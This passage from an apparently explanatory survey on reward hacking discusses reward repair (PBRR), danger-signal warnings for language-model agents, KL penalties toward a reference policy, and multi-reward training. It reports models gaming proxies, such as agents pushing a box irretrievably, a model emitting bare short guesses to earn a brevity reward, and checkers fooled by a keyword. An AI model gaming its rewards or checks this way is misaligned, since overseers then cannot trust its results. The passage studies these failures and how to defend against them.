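The experiments use a simpler version with $C_1=0$, which always compares the current policy with the reference policy, so this bound doesn't cover them. Another theorem shows that the simpler version's policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing. That theorem requires error-free preferences based on regret, but the experiments use noisy simulated preferences based on total reward.

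PBRR matched or beat every alternative in four tasks. Three were adapted from Pan and colleagues, and the fourth was a small grid world. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and fitting a correction without the two added preferences. In every task except traffic control, PBRR's lead over each alternative was statistically significant at some stage. PBRR also performed well with a random reference policy. But each result averages only three runs, and in the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

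The insulin task also shows that someone must decide which reward is the intended one. Here the proxy is the cost of treatment and the intended reward is the patient's health. Pan and colleagues instead treated health risk as the proxy and expected cost as the intended objective of a patient with little money.

People may be able to recognise harm even when they can't compare whole trajectories. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave language-model agents a visible reward in small grid worlds and warned them whenever an action was dangerous. After each round, the agent revised its own written rules. In a task where the agent could push a box irretrievably into a corner, agents that saw only the reward typically earned 45 in visible reward and 35 in hidden reward. Agents that also saw the warnings earned 43 in both.

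Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes exploitation worse. The clearest decline was in a boat race, where the typical hidden reward fell from 20 to −10 for one of the two models. But the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the agent wasn't exploiting it successfully. The warnings came from the hidden reward function, so outside a test somebody would have to supply that knowledge. False warnings on half of the safe steps reduced hidden performance by 15 per cent on average, and by 59 per cent in the worst task.

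### Staying near a reference policy

Designers can also leave the reward as it is and limit how far the agent may go in pursuing it. The agent maximises

$$\hat J(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ now sets the strength of the penalty. When the agent makes a single choice, the solution shifts the probabilities as in the example for Goldilocks' Law, starting from the reference policy and with $\lambda=1/\beta$.

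Suppose the reference driver takes the fast road on 1 per cent of journeys at $q=0.01$, and the written reward again omits a crash penalty of 20. Without the KL penalty, the agent always drives fast and loses 0.35 per journey. At $\beta=1$, it drives fast on 4.6 per cent of journeys and loses 0.016 per journey on average. At $\beta=0.1$, the KL penalty is so weak that the agent drives fast almost every time.

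The same penalty also prevents real improvements. If $q$ is 0.001, the fast road is better by 1.76 even after counting the omitted crash penalty. But at $\beta=1$ the agent takes it on only 6.7 per cent of journeys, giving up an average of about 1.64 per journey. The designers need a reference policy that is already good and some evidence about the intended reward to choose $\beta$.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. In the PBRR experiments, staying near the reference was less effective than repairing the reward, because the reference policies weren't good enough. Some of the tested penalties compared the states an agent visits instead of its actions, as *Correlated Proxies* recommends.

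The penalty can also fail when the proxy's errors are very large. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a billion under the reference model, and its proxy reward is 1,000 too high. Raising its probability to 1 per cent adds only about 0.15 to the divergence but 10 to the expected proxy reward, so an agent could still gain from the change under a strict limit on divergence.

### Combining several rewards

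Designers often add another reward when they know the first leaves something out. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, have a language model write reward terms for a robot and keep those that seem to help. Their method outperformed earlier ones by 25.2 per cent on movement tasks and 6.6 per cent on manipulation, but it requires a separate score of how well the robot has done the task.

A sum of rewards can fail even if each reward measures something the designers want. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. With the correctness reward alone, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved 63 per cent of new problems within four attempts. When the researchers averaged the two rewards, the model learned to give a bare guess of about nine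 tokens and solved 22 per cent.

With equal weights, the written reward encourages this behaviour, because a short guess reliably earns the reward for brevity, while a long solution earns the reward for correctness only when it succeeds. Designers who consider correctness more important could reduce the weight on brevity. Li and colleagues tried this approach with a different second reward, for negative answers, which are seldom correct. A weight of 0.1 on that reward and 0.9 on correctness worked for the 4-billion-parameter model, but 99.9 per cent of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers became negative.

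The training algorithm contributes to this failure because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If none of eight responses is correct and one earns the second reward, that response scores 2.6 standard deviations above the average whether the second reward's weight is 0.5 or 0.1. The reward itself also favours the shortcut on hard problems. If the model succeeds less than one time in nine, a reward of 0.9 for correctness has a lower expected value than a certain 0.1 from the shortcut. Methods that normalise each reward separately or turn one into a constraint also failed in most of the tests.

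Li and colleagues instead give the second reward only when the answer is correct. If the two rewards have equal weight, a wrong answer receives 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short one 1. They prove in a simplified model that training then favours attempts at a correct answer whenever success is possible. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 58 per cent of problems, and its responses were 44 per cent shorter than under the correctness reward alone. Results were similar when the task was to write programs and the rewards were for correctness and speed.

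The designers must know which reward should take priority. Li and colleagues propose training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that changes the model least, reasoning that shortcuts usually require unusual behaviour. Correctness was chosen in every test, but they acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what the designers want. The method also relies on the check for correctness. If that check accepts any response containing "python", a short response containing that word earns the highest reward.
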